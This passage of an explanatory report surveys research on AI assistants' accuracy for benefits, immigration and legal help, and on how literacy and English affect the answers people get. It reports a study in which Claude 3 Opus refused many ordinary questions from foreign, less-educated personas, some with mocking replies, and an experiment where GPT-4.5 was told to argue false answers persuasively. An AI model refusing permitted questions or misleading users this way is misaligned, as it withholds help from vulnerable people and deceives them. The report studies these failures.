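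Agents can also catch mistakes. When the staff supplied a screenshot of a bank statement, Claude pointed out that the balance didn't match the figure on the application. ChatGPT uploaded the screenshot but didn't mention the difference. Neither agent completed the application within an hour without help, and Propel thinks people are unlikely to rely on such agents for SNAP until the agents improve.

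## How often assistants are wrong about immigration and court cases

Judges and opposing parties read what is filed in court, so some AI mistakes end up in published decisions. Since 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content an AI model made up. Most of these fabrications are citations to court cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026.

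Most of these cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The UK share is similar, at 64% of 100 entries in barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), although he counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves. His latest batch includes decisions from the tribunal that hears immigration and asylum appeals.

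Two of Charlotin's entries from November 17, 2025 show what can happen to litigants. In *Cotto v. United States*, a self-represented litigant asked a federal court in Colorado to reconsider a ruling and cited a case that the court could not accept as real. The court denied the request. In *Mattson & Dostal v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, in South Dakota, the other side pointed out fictitious cases in a self-represented filing, and the court gave a warning. Neither entry records a fine, and the Colorado entry doesn't show whether an accurate citation would have changed the result.

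### What the count leaves out

The 59% doesn't show that self-represented litigants are more likely than lawyers to file fabricated citations. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites research finding that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party. A group that large could account for most of the fabrications even if its members were no more careless than lawyers. But many of them never write a legal argument, and the rate of fabrication among those who do could be much higher.

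Charlotin's count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. It includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. Stanford researchers recently made a first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI-assisted writing, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. That figure is uncertain because software that detects AI writing struggles with legal boilerplate.

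The database has 885 US entries in total that involve self-represented parties. If AI had helped with just 1% of the state cases that involve a self-represented party, that would be 150,000 cases a year. Either fabricated citations are rare or courts miss most of them. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". But a busy judge who rejects an argument for some other reason may never look up the case cited for it.

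The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Courts can also take months to rule on a filing, so some of this year's cases probably involve last year's models.

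### Fabricated citations

The best-known measurement is now only of historical interest. Lou and Shin recount that in 2024, Stanford researchers asked public chatbots about federal court cases and found fabrication rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

The newest comparable US test is *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), from Princeton. It covered eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers asked each model to draft 92 legal documents similar to those that had got real filers into trouble. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, about 11 per document, and the researchers looked up every one. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases.

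| Free ChatGPT model | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one in a document with ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats each citation as independent. Fabrications probably cluster, so fewer documents would contain one than the column shows. These rates also can't be compared directly with the 58%, which is a share of answers, not citations.

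GPT-5.1 did worse than a model more than a year older, so progress has not been steady. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the best current models seem much better. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and measured how often they cited a nonexistent law or section when answering from memory. The rate was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models. At 0.2%, a document with ten citations would have about a 2% chance of containing a fabricated one. Court decisions may be harder to cite correctly from memory than statutes, because there are far more of them.

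Some small models remain unreliable. In the Thai test, Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited, and one group of small Thai models invented between 2.0% and 23.8%. A charity or court that built its assistant on a model like these to save money could bring back a problem that the largest companies have nearly solved. It might not need to pay for a proprietary model to avoid this, because two open DeepSeek models also invented few or no sections.

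### Real cases that don't support the argument

A citation can also lead to a real case that doesn't support the claim. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said the problem now often appears as false quotes or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support (Demir 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). These errors are harder to catch because the checker has to read the case, not just confirm that it exists.

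Demir tested how often models make this mistake. He used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each of which cites an earlier case but leaves out what that case decided. The models had to pick the missing ruling from a list of five or choose a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct ruling with one from a different case. Six chat models still picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those passages. When the correct ruling was on the list, each model wrongly chose "none of these" less than 8% of the time.

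A tenant who asks for a case that lets her withhold rent could easily get a real case that doesn't say she can. Demir's result may be too pessimistic for the best assistants, because Demir mostly tested small, cheap models and kept their reasoning at the lowest setting available. The best of the six was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the worst was GPT-4o-mini, which is more than two years old.

Asking a second model to check the citations helps only partly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 84% of the errors but only 53% of the wrong page references, and its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It failed in some cases because it couldn't access commercial legal databases, which most self-represented litigants can't afford.

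### Deadlines, forms and missed defenses

For many people in court, citations matter less than dates and forms. A tenant answering an eviction case, for example, often has to state facts and defenses but doesn't have to cite any case law. None of the tests above measures how often an assistant gives the wrong deadline, recommends the wrong form, names the wrong court or overlooks a defense. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes that range from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client", but gives no rate for them.

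Charlotin's database can't fill this gap because some errors never appear in court records. If a tenant misses her deadline because an assistant miscounted the days, the court enters a default judgment, and nothing in the record mentions AI. Fabricated citations may therefore be the most visible error without being the most common.

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that she is two months behind on rent and asks how to get more time. It drafts a letter to her landlord proposing a payment plan. It doesn't ask about the condition of the apartment, so she never learns that her broken boiler might give her a defense. It also doesn't tell her that the letter won't count as the written answer she must file with the court. She could lose her home even if everything in the reply is true.

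The SNAP results suggest that omissions like these are common, since even the best model missed 23% of the points that experts wanted. Eviction procedure also varies from place to place, so there is little reason to expect models to do better on it. Existing tests of models on legal questions may not reveal the problem. Lou and Shin argue that lawyers have already tidied up the questions in these tests, putting the relevant facts in order and making the stage of the case clear. If so, the scores are closer to an upper limit on how well the models would do for someone who doesn't know which facts matter.

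### Naturalisation rules and their exceptions

The strongest results on immigration come from a test in which the models didn't have to remember the law. In the study of exceptions mentioned earlier, Simpson and colleagues gave models the text of the rules and a neat list of facts about an applicant, and asked whether the applicant qualified. Two parts of the test used real requirements for becoming a British citizen, with 56 scenarios on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got every one right.

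Smaller models did worse on the English requirement. GPT-5-mini got 42 of the 43 scenarios right, while GPT-5-nano got only 21. In all 22 of its mistakes, GPT-5-nano rejected someone who qualified, and a person who believed such an answer might never apply.

The larger models failed on exceptions to exceptions, which the researchers tested with an invented law on spacecraft crews and an insurance policy. The spacecraft law requires "flight readiness". One applicant is 59 and has 1,000 flight hours but no pilot's licence. The rules apply to her as follows:

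1. Flight readiness takes at least 500 hours and a licence. She has the hours but not the licence, so she fails.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt. She is 59, so this doesn't help her.
3. The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. She has no age exemption to lose, so this changes nothing.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission. She has exactly 1,000, so she qualifies.

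Put together, an applicant meets the requirement if any one of these is true:

(500 hours and a licence) or (60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three attempts, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. GPT-5-mini rejected her in two attempts out of three, and GPT-5.4 got her right every time. These were the results for all 68 spacecraft scenarios:

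| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | not retested |

Telling the models to consider each exemption separately didn't solve the problem. With such a prompt, Opus 4.6's wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but it wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped to 65%.

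The paper comes from Aethis, which is piloting a competing rule engine in UK immigration and so gains when the models fail. The engine scored 100% on every part of the test, but the answers counted as correct came from the same formal rules the engine runs. The models' perfect scores on naturalisation are more convincing than their failures, because Aethis had no reason to make its competitors look good. Those scores cover only two requirements, though, and full naturalisation decisions involve others with more complicated exceptions.

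### Visa and asylum questions

Scores are much lower when models answer immigration questions from memory. *ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 101 questions about US immigration law, without web search. The model answered 24.8% of them fully correctly and averaged 1.52 points out of 3.

This is weak evidence of how often immigrants get wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and the expected answers from official documents and other sources, and then marked the results. Some questions make little sense without the source passage, such as one about the vote needed to "waive paragraph (1) in the Senate", which few immigrants would ask. The errors of a small model that Shportun trained are more informative. When asked what an officer should do after finding that an applicant had proved extreme hardship, it said the officer should approve the application. The officer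 can still refuse, so an applicant could mistake a necessary step for a guarantee of approval.

Assistants make fewer errors when given the right documents, but may still make many. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested two small open models on 52 invented profiles of foreign workers. The larger model chose the right type of residence permit for 50% of the profiles without documents and 75% with relevant legal texts. It got every detail of the permit right, including whether the person needed a visa, for 25% without the texts and 35% with them.

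Much of the difficulty was in choosing which rules applied. Algerians, for example, come under a separate agreement between France and Algeria that overrides the ordinary permit rules, so an answer based on those rules could be right for a Moroccan but wrong for an Algerian. Abtout and colleagues designed the test for human resources staff, who can supply a complete profile. Their prompt didn't stress visas, which may explain some of the errors.

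There is very little evidence on asylum and deportation. Shportun's sample has eight questions on each, and Shportun reports scores by subject for only two small models. They averaged between 0.75 and 1.13 points out of 3, but eight questions per subject are too few to make these averages reliable. None of these immigration studies compares answers to the same question in English and in another language.

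They don't measure translation either, which may be one of the riskier uses of an assistant in an asylum case. An asylum claim can depend on whether the applicant's written statement matches what she says later. Suppose she writes in her own language that soldiers took her cousin, and the assistant translates the word as "brother". If she says "cousin" at her interview, the official may think she has changed her story. The English sentence would be fluent and plausible, so a helper who reads only English would see no sign of the error. A test that scored the whole statement for general quality could still rate the translation highly.

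### Recommending a lawyer

An assistant that avoids these errors by telling the person to see a lawyer may still recommend a bad one. Edward Romain, founder of the charity Blind Justice UK, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the best conveyancing solicitors (lawyers who handle property sales) in Doncaster, England. All three put the same firm first, although the Solicitors Regulation Authority had penalized it, according to *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026). For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had shut down seven months earlier. When Romain asked whether a firm in Norwich was a good choice, none of the three mentioned that the firm had been fined for failing to replace clients' money.

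These are only a few questions about property lawyers, so they don't show how often assistants recommend bad firms or how they handle requests for immigration or eviction help. A firm with a past penalty isn't always a poor choice, either. But the cause Romain identified could affect any kind of legal work. The chatbots relied on Google listings and review sites, which display "SRA-regulated" as a mark of quality, and didn't look for the regulator's decisions.

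They did give the disciplinary history when he asked for it directly, but few people looking for a solicitor would think to ask whether the regulator had ever penalized a firm. Blind Justice UK wants AI companies to make their chatbots check the register automatically. It also wants the regulator to publish its sanctions in a form that software can read, and to stop removing decisions from its website after three years.

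## Whether answers get worse for people with weak literacy or English

Most tests of benefits and legal answers use clearly written questions. A man who finds writing hard might type "they stop my food stamp why", and he could get a worse answer than other people for three reasons. The assistant may treat him differently because he seems uneducated or foreign. It may misunderstand his wording. Or he may leave out an important fact, such as that he hasn't returned a form he got last month, because he doesn't know it matters.

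Researchers have studied all three, but mostly with invented users and seldom with questions about benefits. None of the studies below tested an assistant on messages from people whose reading or writing skills had been measured.

### When the user seems uneducated or foreign

The best-known evidence comes from an MIT study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which gave three models 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice. The researchers asked each question with a short biography of the user before it and, for comparison, with no biography. In one biography, Alexei from a small Russian village explains in broken English that he had little schooling and likes fishing and old cars. In another, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate introduces herself in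 perfect English.

One model, Claude 3 Opus, refused far more questions when the user was both foreign and less educated:

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus refused | GPT-4 refused | Llama 3 8B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
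| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography, so limited schooling alone didn't cause the refusals. The other two models did not show this pattern.

The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those Claude gave to less educated users. When one such user asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music, although it gave everyone else the correct answer.

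In the main experiment, all three models also did worse on the misconception questions when the user was less educated or not a native English speaker. A second experiment used biographies that were almost identical except for education and country. Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed between 95.4% and 96.2% whoever was asking. Llama 3 did much worse on science with any of these biographies, including the educated American's, so its drop is weak evidence of prejudice against people with less schooling.

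Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that match what they already believe. A model could learn from these ratings to give less educated users less accurate answers. Training may also have taught Claude to withhold information when it judged that a user might misunderstand.

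The results are a poor guide to assistants in 2026. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in a conference volume only in March of this year, but the models they tested are all more than two years old. They also accept that their biographies caricature people, which may exaggerate the effect. Few people describe their background when they ask about food benefits. However, many assistants now save notes about their users, so a model may have a note that someone left school early even if the person doesn't mention it in their question.

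Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested that situation on newer models and found a much smaller effect. The test covered 100 everyday decisions about subjects such as health, money and law, each with two or three critical points that the user needs to hear. Cahyono ran it on five inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added a line to the assistant's notes about the user, saying for example that English was their second language, that they had left school at 15 or that they had dyslexia. The share of answers that missed a critical point rose by at most eight percentage points. Most of the rises were five points or less and could have been chance, and Cahyono reports the predicted effect as "falsified".

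Cahyono's study doesn't exactly repeat the MIT experiment, because it counted omissions from full answers, while the MIT team counted refusals and wrong choices. AI models also wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in the subjects. Still, the study is the best evidence on recent models, and suggests that they seldom give a much worse answer just because a user has little schooling or weak English.

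### When the user wants a short answer

A preference for short answers made the answers worse than any of those traits did. Cahyono saved the note "Prefers short, simple answers" and asked the same questions again. The share of answers that missed a critical point rose from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Writing "Please keep it simple" in the question itself had a similar effect, though a larger one for GPT-6 Luna, which missed a critical point in 26% of its answers.

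Users may lose information even when they don't ask for short answers. In another part of the test, a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms while talking about something else, such as organizing a garage. The models saved this in 78% to 100% of the chats. When the user later asked about an unrelated subject, four of the five models left out critical points more often. The remark may not be the main reason, because only DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly did worse than it did after the same chat without the remark.

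Across all five models, notes about a user's preferences or anxieties made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical point. Most of this increase comes from differences in answer length. When answers of the same length were compared, the increase was only three percentage points.

Someone at Level 1 in literacy has good reason to want a short answer, but a short answer may leave out the deadline. A long answer may include it in the fifth paragraph, where they won't find it. A graduate who gets a short answer can ask for the long version and read it. Short answers can still include essential details. When a user with a stored preference for short answers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite where to put a generator, the 23-word answer still included the advice to keep it at least 20 feet from the house.

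### When an earlier conversation gives clues

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether what people reveal about themselves in ordinary conversation changes a model's answers. The study used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and a range of chatbots. It placed each conversation before questions on five subjects, including 100 about eligibility for US benefits and 100 about legal rights. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to answer yes or no. The questions were worded identically for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

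Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, although gender made no difference to eligibility. Age, religion and region had particularly strong effects, and in some subjects they changed the answers to at least half of the questions. Kearney and colleagues don't name education among these. They chart its effects but don't discuss them, and they didn't analyze English proficiency. Region of birth is only a rough substitute for proficiency, since many people born in Africa or Asia speak excellent English.

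A difference can be statistically clear and still be tiny, especially with 8,011 conversations. The researchers measure the average effects in log odds, where

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and p is the chance that the model gives a particular answer. On the legal questions, the effects of education appear to be around 0.04 or less. A shift of 0.04 would move a 50% chance to 51%. Larger shifts on individual questions could cancel out in this average, so some people may still have got noticeably different answers.

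The study measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a model that gave everyone the same wrong answer would get a perfect score. The benefits questions do have correct answers, half yes and half no. If a model says yes to women slightly less often, women who don't qualify will get fewer wrong answers, but women who qualify will get more, and only they would lose money by believing them.

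### Spelling, grammar and organization

The cleanest test of whether writing style can confuse an assistant, even when every important fact is included, uses medical exam questions. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite each question in several styles without adding or removing clinical facts. One style imitated a person with limited health literacy and weak digital skills, who writes in simple, slightly vague language. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% of these versions right, compared with 82.6% of the originals.

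The best score was 83.4%, on original questions that came with expert instructions about how to reason. The one-point gap between the low-literacy and expert versions was the only statistically clear difference among the styles. Jin and colleagues may still underestimate the problem, because an AI model's imitation of weak writing is probably tidier than what people with weak literacy write, and multiple-choice options give clues to what a muddled question is about.

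A Harvard study found much larger drops. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used software to rewrite test questions in the style of beginners in English with eight different first languages. They also added typing errors at several levels. These are GPT-5.2's results on school mathematics problems, next to the share of rewritten questions that kept their meaning and key facts, according to human readers:

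| Version | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Kept meaning and key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | – |
| Few typing errors | 95.5% | 88.3% |
| Many typing errors | 91.0% | 63.3% |
| Second-language style | 71.7% to 87.4% | 60.0% to 73.3% |

The second-language scores range from 71.7% for the Arabic style to 87.4% for the French style. The Spanish style scored 72.6%, and adding a few typing errors lowered that only to 72.0%.

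The rewriting often damaged the questions. If GPT-5.2 had still got 96.8% of the intact questions right and failed every damaged one, it would have scored between 58% and 71% on the second-language versions. It scored higher than that, so the damage could explain the whole drop.

However, the typing errors suggest that it may not. Adding many typing errors damaged about as many questions as the second-language rewriting did, yet GPT-5.2 still got 91% right, so it could apparently recover much of what the human readers counted as lost. Perhaps a misspelled word is easier to repair than a sentence whose new word order changes who gave how many apples to whom. The readers also checked only a sample of questions from six tests, including ten from the mathematics test, so the two columns don't match exactly. Liu and colleagues say that their results don't establish discrimination against people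 who speak English as a second language.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a third study, looks separately at five parts of writing skill: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation. The researchers took real requests in Chinese for help with emails, summaries, stories and other writing, and had an AI model translate them into English at different skill levels, from 1 to 4 for each part. One of the weakest versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They gave 5,000 translated requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another AI model then rated the answers from 1 to 5, using a clean translation of each request as a guide to what the person had wanted.

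Each step up in one skill raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. A single step makes little difference, but a person who is weak in one skill is often weak in the others too. The calculation covered four skills and left out organization because it overlapped too much with the rest. If the effects add up, as the calculation assumes, an answer to a request at the bottom level in all four skills would rate roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points below an answer to a request at the top level. By comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

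The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but their answers tended to be poorly organized when the user's message was, and to use a limited vocabulary when the user did. A tenant who sends a muddled request for a letter to her landlord may get back a correctly spelled but muddled letter. If she wants an eviction notice explained, though, the simpler vocabulary may help her.

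Along with content, spelling and punctuation had the largest effect on the overall rating, perhaps because they affect how clear the request is. The results for individual skills aren't very stable, though. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, organization made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The AI model's ratings also agreed only moderately with human readers' ratings.

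The effect of content may come from missing information rather than style. At the lowest content level, a request's ideas are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so the request probably lacks information that the model needs. None of the requests was a question about benefits or immigration, where a missing detail can reverse the answer.

### Facts the user leaves out

A person asking about an eviction may write clearly and still not mention the broken boiler or the date on the notice. Lou and Shin argue that the main legal benchmarks for AI models don't test for this problem, because lawyers have already tidied up the questions. They call this preparation "lawyering" and distinguish it from legal reasoning, which is applying the law to a clear question.

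They also argue that progress on these benchmarks could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. A model that reasons better is most useful to someone who can give it the right facts. A self-represented litigant may gain less, and nobody would notice, because the benchmarks don't measure how well the model helps her. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that better models don't also get better at asking for missing facts.

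There is good evidence that people without lawyers leave out important facts. Lou and Shin cite a 2011 survey in which US federal judges and court clerks complained that self-represented litigants omitted material information or buried it in a long story. They also describe an experiment, published in 2022, in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims for a mock online court based on the same facts. The lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions.

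But both sources are about lay people in general, not people with low literacy. A graduate facing her first eviction may not know that the boiler matters either. She may be better at finding out, or more likely to paste in the whole notice, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. Someone with weak writing skills has another reason to leave things out, because every extra sentence takes effort. Speaking to the assistant could reduce that effort, but he still wouldn't know which facts to mention.

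Lou and Shin ran a small experiment of their own with 100 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on law school exams. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word.
- They put 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
- They put two sentences of scenery between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

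Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The researchers say the results are only suggestive. With 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The questions are also very different from those an eviction case would raise. For example, one asks about the contract of an expert who values a property in the Swiss canton of Lucerne.

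The experiment's biggest limitation is that every question still contains all the facts the model needs, so the results cover messy writing but not missing information. The messy writing is also unusual, since few people misspell every second word, and a worried tenant is more likely to write about her landlord's rude phone calls than about mountain lakes. Lou and Shin expect such half-relevant details to confuse models more than descriptions of scenery do.

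The evidence cited on missing information comes from other research, most of it from 2025. In one study, when users left out details, models filled them in 41.1% of the time, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points compared with complete prompts. In another, training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither was about people seeking legal help.

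A model that guesses a user's situation may be right most of the time, because it will tend to assume the most common one, but its errors will fall on people whose situation is unusual. If an assistant assumes that everyone who asks about SNAP is a US citizen, for example, its mistakes will mainly affect immigrants, many of whom also have limited English. They would get worse answers even if their English had no effect on the assistant's responses.

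### How large the gap is

Answers probably get worse for people with weak literacy or English mainly because their questions leave out facts, although the evidence is indirect. The studies that kept the facts the same but changed the wording or the user's background found small gaps in recent models, apart from the disputed mathematics results. By contrast, letting models ask follow-up questions raised their average score in Vals AI's SNAP test by about 24 points, roughly equal to the best model's entire shortfall.

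People in every group leave facts out of their opening questions, so only part of those 24 points can be a gap between groups. The gap could be close to zero if educated users leave out the same facts, or large if they usually include them. The 24-point upper limit is also uncertain, because the gain was much smaller in the first version of the test.

For a person who gives the same facts as everyone else, the assistant's overall error rate matters much more than any difference in how it treats them. In the medical test, simple wording lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while GPT-5.4-mini got more than 16% of the questions wrong in every style. Making assistants treat all users the same would therefore remove only a small share of the wrong answers that people with low literacy get.

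But even a modest gap would add to the other disadvantages. In the invented example of Ray and Dana, Ray, who has low literacy, had 3.2 times Dana's risk of a lasting mistake even though both got wrong answers 20% of the time. If his error rate rose to 25% because of his wording or background, his risk would be four times hers. If he also left out enough facts to raise the rate to 40%, his risk would be 6.4 times hers.

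All of these studies used questions in English. Someone with limited English can often avoid awkward wording by asking in Spanish or Chinese, an option that a native English speaker with low literacy doesn't have. Anyone who does this depends on how well the assistant explains American or British rules in that language.

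## Whether people notice a wrong answer and act on it

Suppose an assistant tells the 57-year-old cashier in Alabama that she doesn't have to report her shorter work week. To catch the mistake before she loses her benefits, she has to suspect the answer, find a better source and understand it.

Low literacy probably makes each of these harder. Someone who reads few official documents has little to compare the answer with, so a wrong one is less likely to seem odd. People with limited literacy may take the first answer they find without checking it, and they struggle to tell good information from bad, according to *Challenges with navigation and search*, guidance from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). They also search more slowly, give up sooner and tend to open only one or two results, according to ODPHP's *Using search*. If the cashier opened only the Alabama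 page on simplified reporting, it would seem to confirm the mistake, because the rule that applies to her is in the federal regulations.

This guidance is about websites, and an assistant removes some of the difficulties it describes, such as having to spell a search term correctly or choose among ten links. The cashier could even paste in the regulation and ask the assistant to put it in plain words, though she would then be relying on the assistant to correct itself.

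### Wrong answers that sound right

People judge advice partly by how it sounds. A neighbor who isn't sure of a rule usually hesitates, and a fake letter often has spelling mistakes, but an AI assistant's wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones.

Laypeople may miss differences in quality that experts see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences, while the laypeople rated all three favorably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample was very small. All ten laypeople were university students or graduates, so a lack of schooling can't explain the result.

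False answers can also be as persuasive as true ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 psychology students discuss science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It changed the student's mind 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had been very unsure of these answers, as people often are when they ask about benefits. Across the paper's four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident.

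These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie.

### Learning which answers to distrust

People can learn from an assistant's mistakes if they find out about them. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart. Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of their own answers. In the experiment with 123 students, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them.

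Benefit claimants rarely get clear feedback on an assistant's advice. The agency may take a month to decide, and its letter may not show which piece of advice caused the problem. A woman who doesn't apply because an assistant wrongly told her she doesn't qualify gets no letter. Many claimants could use an assistant for years without learning which of its answers to doubt.

### Who checks

The interviews by Jo and colleagues give the closest look at how SNAP applicants treat a chatbot's answers. The ten participants read a sample rejection letter, then asked the chatbot about the letter or their own cases. The researchers measured trust through the interviews and a short survey, with separate questions about the chatbot's competence, its integrity and whether it had the user's interests at heart. They didn't vary how trustworthy the chatbot seemed.

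The chatbot made the rules easier to learn, but people then had the extra work of checking its answers. One participant liked not having to "sit on the phone for an hour on hold", but would still look for the official website and call the SNAP office "just to double-check". People who call anyway save no time on the phone, though they may ask a better question.

Five of the ten participants accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, even though Jo and colleagues had warned them about mistakes. The researchers describe this as possible overtrust, but they didn't formally test the chatbot's accuracy, and accepting a correct answer does no harm. The participants may also have been less careful with a sample letter than they would be with their own.

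A larger experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never looked at any. Participants were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that the wrong answers gave them little reason for suspicion. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less and accepted more of the wrong answers.

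Opening more websites didn't make people more accurate, possibly because of the questions. Yazan and colleagues chose them because online sources conflict on the answers, and the chatbot's wrong answer was usually one that a searcher would also find. SNAP's work rules can cause the same problem, since a search may still turn up pages with the old age limit. Someone whose food budget is at stake might search harder than the participants, who earned only ten pence extra per question.

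People were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong if it had a friendly tone, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The friendly tone seemed to increase agreement by about as much when the chatbot was right, although that result wasn't statistically clear. Jo and colleagues want benefits assistants to show empathy, because shame keeps some people from applying, but they recognize that this warmth could also make a mistaken answer easier to accept, and they call for caution.

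### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

People seem about as willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice as on a lawyer's. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed people in the UK 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law. Half of the advice each person saw came from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and half from lawyers. In two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9:

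| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice? | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

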